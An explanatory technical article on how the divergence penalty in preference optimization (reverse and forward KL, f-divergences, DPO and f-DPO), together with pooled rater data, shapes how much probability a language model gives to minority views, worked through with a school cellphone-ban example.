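# How the choice of divergence in preference optimization affects the range of views a language model expresses

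## Preference optimization, divergences and what a range of views means

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which people compare pairs of responses and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. Developers usually also keep the model close to an earlier version of itself by penalizing the divergence between the two, a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. There are many divergences, and the choice affects how much probability remains for the less popular answer on questions that divide people.

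Whether to ban cellphones in class is a question of that kind. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans now support than oppose all-day school cellphone bans* (2026), 77% of U.S. adults support such a ban for middle and high school students, 18% oppose it and 6% are unsure. Among people with a view, the split is roughly 80 to 20. Suppose someone asks a language model the question a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model could support the ban every time, since most people hold that view. It could support the ban about 800 times and oppose it about 200 times, or it could set out both positions every time. A training method that produces one of these behaviors may be a poor way to get another.

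### From comparisons to an objective

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens along the way gives the probability of a whole response, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

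$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y_t is the t-th token of the response, and y_{<t} are the tokens before it. π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which reinforcement learning calls a policy.

The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start from a model that only continues text. When Lambert gives such a model an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it adds the right name and then continues with scraps of web pages. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts with good answers until it replies to questions. The result normally serves as the reference model,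 π_ref, and the later steps should not move the model too far from it.

Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Call the preferred response y_w and the other y_l. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) do in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It makes the chance of each choice depend on the two scores:

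$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The reward r(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z}) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards, the reward gap, affects how often people choose each response. With a gap of 0, they choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, they choose it 95% of the time. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the comparisons.

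The third step uses the reward model to train the policy. Simply maximizing the reward would be a mistake for anyone who cares about variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie exactly. Better exploration doesn't help, and neither does a perfect reward model, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average reward. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

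$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the expected reward of responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, defined below, and β is the penalty strength; a small β lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and the policy should keep its variety instead of collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

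Developers have changed how large a penalty they apply. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert recounts that the first work applying RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a set value, and that developers later switched to a small fixed β. Several 2026 recipes for models that use tools over many steps, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty for diverging from a reference model.

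With the penalty in place, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model times a factor that rises with the reward, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model because there are too many possible responses.

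Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids the sum. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the policy in training in place of π* leaves a loss that developers can minimize directly on the comparisons:

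$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The expectation is over the recorded triples of prompt, preferred response and dispreferred response. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability of preferring y_w is one half. Training then increases the difference between the two logarithms. This can happen even when both responses become less probable, as long as the probability of the dispreferred one falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared.

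DPO still includes the reverse KL penalty through the formula for π*, though its loss has no penalty term. A different divergence would give a different relation between reward and policy, and hence a different loss.

### The two directions of KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples drawn from P, so swapping P and Q generally changes its value. When used as a penalty, reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over samples from the policy π, while forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over samples from the reference model π_ref.

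Suppose the reference model supports the phone ban in 80% of its responses and opposes it in 20%, and training has moved the policy to 99% and 1%. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.20), which is 0.211 − 0.030 = 0.181. The forward KL is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.01), or −0.170 + 0.599 = 0.429. The same calculation for other policies gives:

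| Policy's share for the minority answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (same as reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| 1% | 0.181 | 0.429 |
| 0.1% | 0.217 | 0.882 |
| 0 | 0.223 | infinite |

Forward and reverse KL barely differ when the policy gives the minority answer 10% of the time, but the gap between them widens as that share approaches zero. Reverse KL weights each answer by the policy's own probability, so it levels off at ln(1/0.80) = 0.223, its value when the policy never gives the minority answer. Forward KL keeps weighting that answer by the reference model's 20%, so it grows without limit.

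The comparison reverses if the reference model is the one that underrepresents the minority view. Suppose it gives the two views 99% and 1%, and the policy moves back to the public's 80% and 20%. The reverse KL is then 0.429 and the forward KL is 0.181. A reverse KL penalty therefore fairly strongly discourages restoring a view that supervised fine-tuning has nearly removed. Neither direction inherently favors minority views, because each measures distance from the reference model, whatever views that model expresses.

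### Penalty or fit

Training can use a divergence in two ways, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing them up. A penalty divergence is subtracted from the reward to keep the policy near the reference model, as above. A fitting divergence measures how far the policy is from a target distribution that developers fix in advance, and training minimizes it.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the policy to the training data. Lambert shows that its loss differs from the forward KL between the data and the policy only by a constant. If 80 of 100 example answers support the phone ban and 20 oppose it, the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces that split. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, and nothing in its loss pushes the majority view above 80%.

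The standard preference objective blurs the difference, because reverse KL plays both parts in it. Write J(π) for the expected reward minus the penalty on a given prompt. Substituting the formula for π* gives an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so maximizing reward minus a reverse KL penalty toward π_ref is the same as fitting the policy to the target π* by reverse KL. Both divergences are reverse KL, but the penalty compares the policy with the reference model, while the fit compares it with π*, the reference model reweighted by the reward. This equivalence holds only when β is above zero, because π* is undefined without the penalty.

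Maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty differs from a forward KL fit. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradient of this penalized objective is not a forward KL gradient, and that the objective has a different target, which need not cover every good answer. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives a separate optimal policy for each direction of the penalty.

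Researchers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a cluster of probable responses. These labels describe how a policy fits a target distribution. If the policy is too limited to match a target with two clusters, it tends to concentrate on one of them under reverse KL and to spread over both under forward KL. If it can match the target exactly, the best solution under either divergence is the target itself. By contrast, changing the divergence used as a penalty changes the best solution even for a perfectly flexible policy.

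*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics problems, applies the label "mode-covering" to a forward KL penalty because it penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to outputs the reference model supports. That is a fair description of the penalty term alone, but the effect of the whole objective also depends on the reward and on β. Reverse KL worked better in those experiments. According to the paper, this was probably because forward KL kept the outputs more spread out than was useful for mathematics. The result is weak guidance for survey questions, where spread may be desirable.

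Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the target distribution from approximating it. Either step can go wrong without the other. A policy that always supports the phone ban may be a bad approximation to a balanced target, or an excellent approximation to a target that gave the opposing view no probability.

### Three kinds of pluralism

None of this settles what the target should be. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can represent differing views. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a given population is. On the phone ban, it would support the ban in about 80% of samples and oppose it in about 20%. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers, which it can do by combining them in a single response.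 A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a given perspective on request, so it argues against the ban when asked to answer as an opponent.

A model can lose all variety on the plain question and still be steerable, because the policy has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, and a request for the opponent's case is a different prompt. The model could support the ban in all thousand original conversations and still argue well against it when a user asks.

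The Overton definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They put answers that anyone can conclusively verify in a separate category. Frequency matching does not exclude unreasonable answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the standard worry about this with a misconception that half of people believe. They say a model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

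Distributional pluralism also requires choosing which population the model should match. Pew Research Center found 57% support for the in-class ban among adults under 30 and 85% among those 65 and over, so a model matched to all adults would match neither group. Even a model that matches the overall population perfectly can be far off for groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, where two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses the two. Its overall average is still correct at 0.5. They also note that a concentrated distribution is correct when the population largely agrees, so low variety is not by itself a fault.

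A model that sets out both sides every time shows no variety in position between samples, but each sample covers both sides. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) observed a shift in this direction in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 before and after its alignment training, sampled five responses to each, and had GPT-4 sort the responses by stance. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The aligned chat model mostly gave both perspectives, and its stance varied less from sample to sample. This shift would lower a measure of variety between samples but raise a count of the views within each response.

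A divergence depends only on the first of these, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses and not their content. Imagine a reference model that supports the ban in 45% of responses, opposes it in 10% and presents both sides in the other 45%. One policy always supports the ban and another always presents both sides, each keeping the reference model's wording within its category. Both policies have the same reverse KL from the reference model, ln(1/0.45) or about 0.80, and both have infinite forward KL. They also tie on every other f-divergence, the family that includes both KL directions, because all f-divergences are calculated from the probabilities alone.

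The divergence is also computed over whole responses rather than views. The probability of "support" is the total probability of every text that supports the ban, however phrased, and the reverse KL over responses is exactly the sum of a part for the shares of the views and a part for the wording within each view. A policy can keep its 80/20 split and still have a large divergence because it has settled on a few stock phrasings. A measured KL therefore limits how far the views can have moved, but we can't tell from it alone how much of the change was in the views.

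The reward, or the examples in the training data, determines whether the model learns the one-sided policy or the balanced one. If the people comparing responses like balanced answers, preference optimization will produce more of them. Sorensen and colleagues caution that people also tend to prefer assertive answers, which works against balance. Developers can also deliberately reward covering several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to put several perspectives into one response.

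## How pooled preference data turn disagreement into a reward gap

Preference optimization reduces the raters' disagreement to a single number before any divergence enters the calculation. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a response that supports the phone ban (A) to one that opposes it (B), and write Δ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

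which is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.8. That gives Δ = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. DPO, whose loss comes from the same model, arrives at the same number. More comparisons make the estimate more precise but don't change what it estimates.

Very different populations can produce this gap. Four in five raters might always choose A while the fifth always chooses B, every rater might be unsure and pick A 80% of the time, or 60% might always choose A while the other 40% toss a coin. Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish the first two cases, because raters with firm views would always repeat their answer, while unsure raters would repeat it only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The standard loss doesn't depend on who made which comparison, so it can't use repeated answers to tell these cases apart, even when the dataset contains them.

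The gap also depends on who the raters are. If opponents of the ban make up 10% of the rating pool instead of 20%, the gap rises to log 9, about 2.20. If developers collect several votes on each pair but keep only the majority's choice, A wins every recorded comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite gap minimizes it.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

Disagreement is common in the datasets developers use. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) reports it on 39% of the roughly 10,000 response pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that most cases came from factors such as underspecified prompts and differences of taste in response style, rather than from contested moral or political questions. This result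 still counts against treating disagreement as random error, as a Bradley-Terry reward model with a single score per response does.

Pan and colleagues replace DPO's single winner with a soft label between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly the annotators agree. This avoids the unbounded reward gap that majority labels cause, but a soft label of 0.8 still produces a gap of log 4, the same as training on the separate votes. Their test for disputed pairs is also poorly suited to preserving the proportions of views, because it gives a predicted tie the top score of 1 and a predicted 80/20 split only 0.7, even if the raters did split 80/20.

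### Pooled rewards follow a Borda count

With more than two responses, the rewards have to fit many win rates at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, because otherwise a small change in its reward would lower the loss. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often on average gets a higher reward.

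Suppose 55% of raters rank an all-day phone ban first, a ban in class second and no ban last, while 45% rank the ban in class first, no ban second and the all-day ban last. If raters compare every pair equally often, the win rates are:

| Response | Against all-day ban | Against ban in class | Against no ban | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-day ban | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Ban in class | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
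| No ban | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

The in-class ban gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers the all-day ban to it, so pooling can favor a compromise over the majority's preference. But the outcome depends on how often each response appears in the dataset. If the no-ban response makes up less than a tenth of the sampled responses, and the other two are equally common, the all-day ban gets the highest reward even though no rater has changed their mind.

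*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. The paper reports the same sensitivity with survey answers about how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle, where the Borda ranking also differed from a ranking by average reward.

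Borda counts record which answer wins each comparison but not by how much, so they can miss a minority's strong preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value an answer at 0.6 without the grant information and 0.5 with it. The other 20% value it at 0 without the information and 1 with it. Average utility is then 0.60 with the information and 0.48 without it. If each user picks the answer they value more, 80% of comparisons favor leaving the information out, and the fitted reward for that answer is higher by log 4 even though its average utility is lower.

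Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the response they value more, no algorithm can always determine which response has the higher average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. The fitted ranking is correct, however, if individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, so a rule that gives strong preferences less weight is sometimes safer.

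### How much average utility pooling can lose

Real choices are noisier than that, and the noise carries some information about strength of preference, because people pick a slightly better response only slightly more than half the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses x over y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The number s, the same for everyone, measures how reliably choices follow utilities (the paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength). They then define the distortion of a training method as the worst case, over populations, reference models and limits on divergence, of

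$$\frac{\text{highest average utility of any policy within the allowed KL of the reference}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could, on average, have been twice as well off.

They compare RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this model, with Nash learning from human feedback. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed that method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, without assuming that each response has a single score, and then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With unlimited comparisons, the bounds are:

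| Method | No limit on KL | With a limit on KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s for large s, at most of order s² | can grow exponentially in s; unbounded for some correlated ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | about s/2 for large s | about s/2 for large s |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about s/2 for large s | at least about s/2 for large s |

The exact form of the s/2 bound is (s/2)(1 + e^{-s})/(1 − e^{-s}). If a user picks their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, s is log 99, about 4.6, and this bound is 2.34. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of this bound, about 5.5.

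An example shows why no method can avoid the lower bound. In it, 19% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With s at 4.6, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel almost exactly, so every pair of responses splits the raters about 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others, but a method with one comparison per user cannot identify it. Several comparisons per user might help, since each user's answers would be correlated, but RLHF and Nash learning as usually run don't use this correlation.

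The exponential bound for RLHF comes from a different failure, one that hurts the majority. In an example with responses a, b and c, one user in 25 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The rest value c at 1, a at about 0.22 and b at 0. Nearly every comparison of a or b is against c, which beats both by a wide margin, but b wins slightly more often than a (4.9% against 4.6%) because a few users strongly prefer it. So b gets a higher reward than a, although 70% of users would choose a over b. This does no harm if the policy is free to produce c. But if the reference model almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps it rare, training moves the policy toward b, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for a.

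Developers can largely avoid that case. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the reference model and the distribution that supplied the compared responses. When the two match, RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion of order s, which is the best possible up to a constant. Old or borrowed preference datasets are therefore riskier than fresh comparisons of the reference model's own responses.

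All of these results concern a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, a policy that can take any distribution over them, and raters drawn at random from the population of users. Their measure of a method is average utility, and Gölz and colleagues say that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population. Nash learning has good bounds, but without a penalty it would put all of its probability on the phone ban in the original two-response case, because the ban wins 80% of comparisons.

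### Raters favor familiar wording

So far the reward has reflected only what raters want. It may also reflect how familiar a response looks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators systematically favor typical text, and they model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

plus noise, where λ is the weight on typicality and the base model's log-probability stands in for how typical a response is. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, in which both responses had the same correctness rating. Responses that a base model found more probable still got higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated λ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07.

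With the usual reverse KL penalty, this term raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + λ/β. If λ equals β, the power is 2, and an 80/20 split between two equally good answers becomes about 94/6. The size of the effect in a real model is less certain than the formula suggests. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates λ from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so the estimates can't be used directly in the exponent. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, because a typical response may be clearer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text quality falls at both ends of the probability range, so some preference for probable text may be justified.

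Larger datasets won't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it. Replacing human raters with language models may not help much either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes earlier findings that model judges favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

### Views that nobody gets to compare

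Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how narrow that choice usually is. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and picked a favorite from four responses to each. The researchers hand-curated three of the four, making one balanced and placing the other two at opposite ends of a value dimension. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional to secular-rational values and survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

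People in every country varied widely. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed each answer on the same dimensions. In English, all 21 models gave answers that almost exclusively favored secular-rational and self-expression values, and the region those answers covered contained only 41% of the human preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. The 41% is the share of people who scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions, so it measures overlap in range and doesn't show that the models matched how common each view was among those people.

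A preference dataset built from such models has the same gap. When the researchers sampled four independent responses to a prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably increase these rates. Asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised them to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set.

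The sampling method also affected training. With independently sampled responses, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method all did poorly at steering models toward particular values, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. All three did better with negatively correlated candidates from a single model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its response sets have ratings from at least ten annotators each, so researchers can study how opinion splits on a single item.

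### Keeping groups apart, and what it costs

One way to avoid the problems of pooling is to model groups of raters separately. Gölz and colleagues describe a family of methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, that sort raters into clusters by their choices, fit a reward model to each cluster and optimize the policy for whichever cluster is worst off. In the Pell Grant example, such a method would include the grant information in about 55% of answers, giving both income groups an average utility of 0.55. Low-income students do far better than under pooling, which pushes their utility toward zero. But always including the information would give a higher overall average, 0.60. The maximin rule rejects that option because it leaves the high-income group at 0.50, even though the information only mildly annoys high-income students and greatly benefits low-income ones.

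That calculation assumed known utilities, but comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends partly on where the developer sets each group's zero point. Sorting raters into types also requires several comparisons from each person. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 60 simulated raters to test a method that keeps groups separate. The raters were programmed as three equal groups who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, and real raters are unlikely to divide so clearly.

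*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) takes the groups as given and lets them overlap, so one person might count as young, a parent and a coffee expert. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, the paper's method, trains one policy whose distribution over responses depends on the user's groups. The policy's average utility in each group, measured against the best single distribution for that group, approaches the distortion bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it every time, the distortion for that group approaches 1. This guarantee is stronger than that of group-robust methods that minimize the largest training loss of any group, because a low loss doesn't ensure high utility.

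One test of the groupwise method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings for measuring utility. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random, without training, gave 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Distortion in the worst-served group was 1.07 for the groupwise method and 1.36 for Nash learning. Random choice did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were false.

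The drawbacks mostly concern data and privacy. The error bound for a group depends on how many of its members provide comparisons, so a group that makes up 2% of users needs a total sample about ten times larger than a group that makes up 20% for the same bound. Adding more groups takes relatively little extra data, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. Developers must choose the groups in advance and know each user's memberships in training and in use. The result is also closer to personalization than to pluralism, because different users get different answers and someone whose group largely agrees may never see opposing views.

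Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect disagreement without group labels. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, and a wide distribution is a sign of disagreement. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses when trained on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. Developers can then train the policy on the low end of each distribution. In these experiments, scoring responses this way made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. On a question of opinion, it would penalize any answer that a minority strongly dislikes, and might well leave only bland ones.

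### Losses that no divergence can undo

When developers optimize a pooled reward, the raters affect the trained policy only through that reward. Two populations that produce the same rewards therefore lead to the same policy under reverse KL, forward KL or any other penalty, given the same reference model and β. Changing the penalty cannot reveal whether a reward gap of log 4 came from firm dissenters or from general uncertainty, and it cannot identify the response that 19% of users care about when the pooled data look like coin tosses.

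A different divergence can't correct a reward that ranks two responses the wrong way round either. For a penalty from the f-divergence family with a differentiable f, the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \text{constant}$$

for every response to which it gives positive probability. Because f is convex, its derivative f′ never decreases, so a response with a higher reward always gains at least as much, relative to the reference model, as one with a lower reward. In the Pell Grant example, every such penalty lets training shift probability away from the grant information, and the divergence and β determine only how far. A large β limits the damage only by keeping the minority answer near its share in the reference model, whatever the minority's own ratings were.

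## How each divergence penalty divides probability between majority and minority views

For a given reward and reference model, the penalty determines how much probability the less popular answer keeps. In the phone ban example, the 80/20 split among raters gives a reward gap of log 4. If the reference model supports and opposes the ban equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy opposes the ban in about 35 of every thousand conversations under a forward KL penalty and about one of every million under reverse KL.

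### From a convex function to an optimal policy

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, an f-divergence is

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right),$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 that curves strictly upward around 1. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. When developers use an f-divergence as a penalty, P is the policy and Q is the reference model, so the ratio is

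$$u(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. A response with u = 2 has become twice as likely, and one with u = 0.1 has become ten times rarer.

The optimal policy maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence. Suppose a policy moves a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. For each unit of probability that a response gains, the expected reward rises by r(y) and the penalty rises by βf′(u(y)), where f′ is the derivative of f. At the optimum no such move can help, so the net gain r(y) − βf′(u(y)) must be the same for every response that has positive probability. Calling this common value Λ and rearranging gives

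$$f'(u(y)) = \frac{r(y) - \Lambda}{\beta}.$$

Λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it differs between penalties. Solving for u(y) then gives the optimal policy for each divergence.

For reverse KL, f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1. Taking exponentials shows that u(y) is proportional to e^{r(y)/β}, which gives the formula for π* that DPO is based on.

For forward KL, f(u) = −log u and f′(u) = −1/u. The condition becomes β/u(y) = Λ − r(y), so

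$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Λ has to be larger than the highest reward, since otherwise some response would have a negative or infinite probability.

For an α-divergence with α between 0 and 1, f′(u) = (1 − u^{−α})/α, which leads to a power law:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[1 + \frac{\alpha\,(\Lambda - r(x,y))}{\beta}\right]^{-1/\alpha}.$$

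As α approaches 0, this formula becomes the exponential formula for reverse KL, and at α = 1 it is the forward KL formula with Λ shifted by β.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of the two distributions with their average. In the version used here, f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) and f′(u) = log(2u/(1 + u)). Writing k(y) for e^{(r(y) − Λ)/β}, the condition is 2u/(1 + u) = k, and therefore

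$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{k(y)}{2 - k(y)}.$$

Minority views are affected most by how f′ behaves near u = 0. Λ cancels when we compare two responses, so their values of f′ must differ by the reward gap divided by β. When β is small, this difference is large, and nearly all of it has to come from a low f′ for the losing response. Under reverse KL, f′ depends on log u, which falls slowly as u shrinks, so u must become exponentially small. Under forward KL, f′ depends on −1/u, which falls much faster, so a moderate drop in u is enough.

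### A loss without a normalizing constant

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, used this condition to extend DPO to other divergences. The method is called f-DPO. DPO works because log Z(x) cancels in the difference between two rewards. With another divergence, a divisor Z(x) would end up inside f′, where it doesn't cancel, and estimating it would take many samples from the model. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the constant as Λ, which stands outside f′, so that the reward is βf′(u(y)) + Λ. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model removes Λ and leaves the loss

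$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

With the reverse KL f′, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. With the forward KL f′, the expression inside σ is β[π_ref(y_l)/π(y_l) − π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)].

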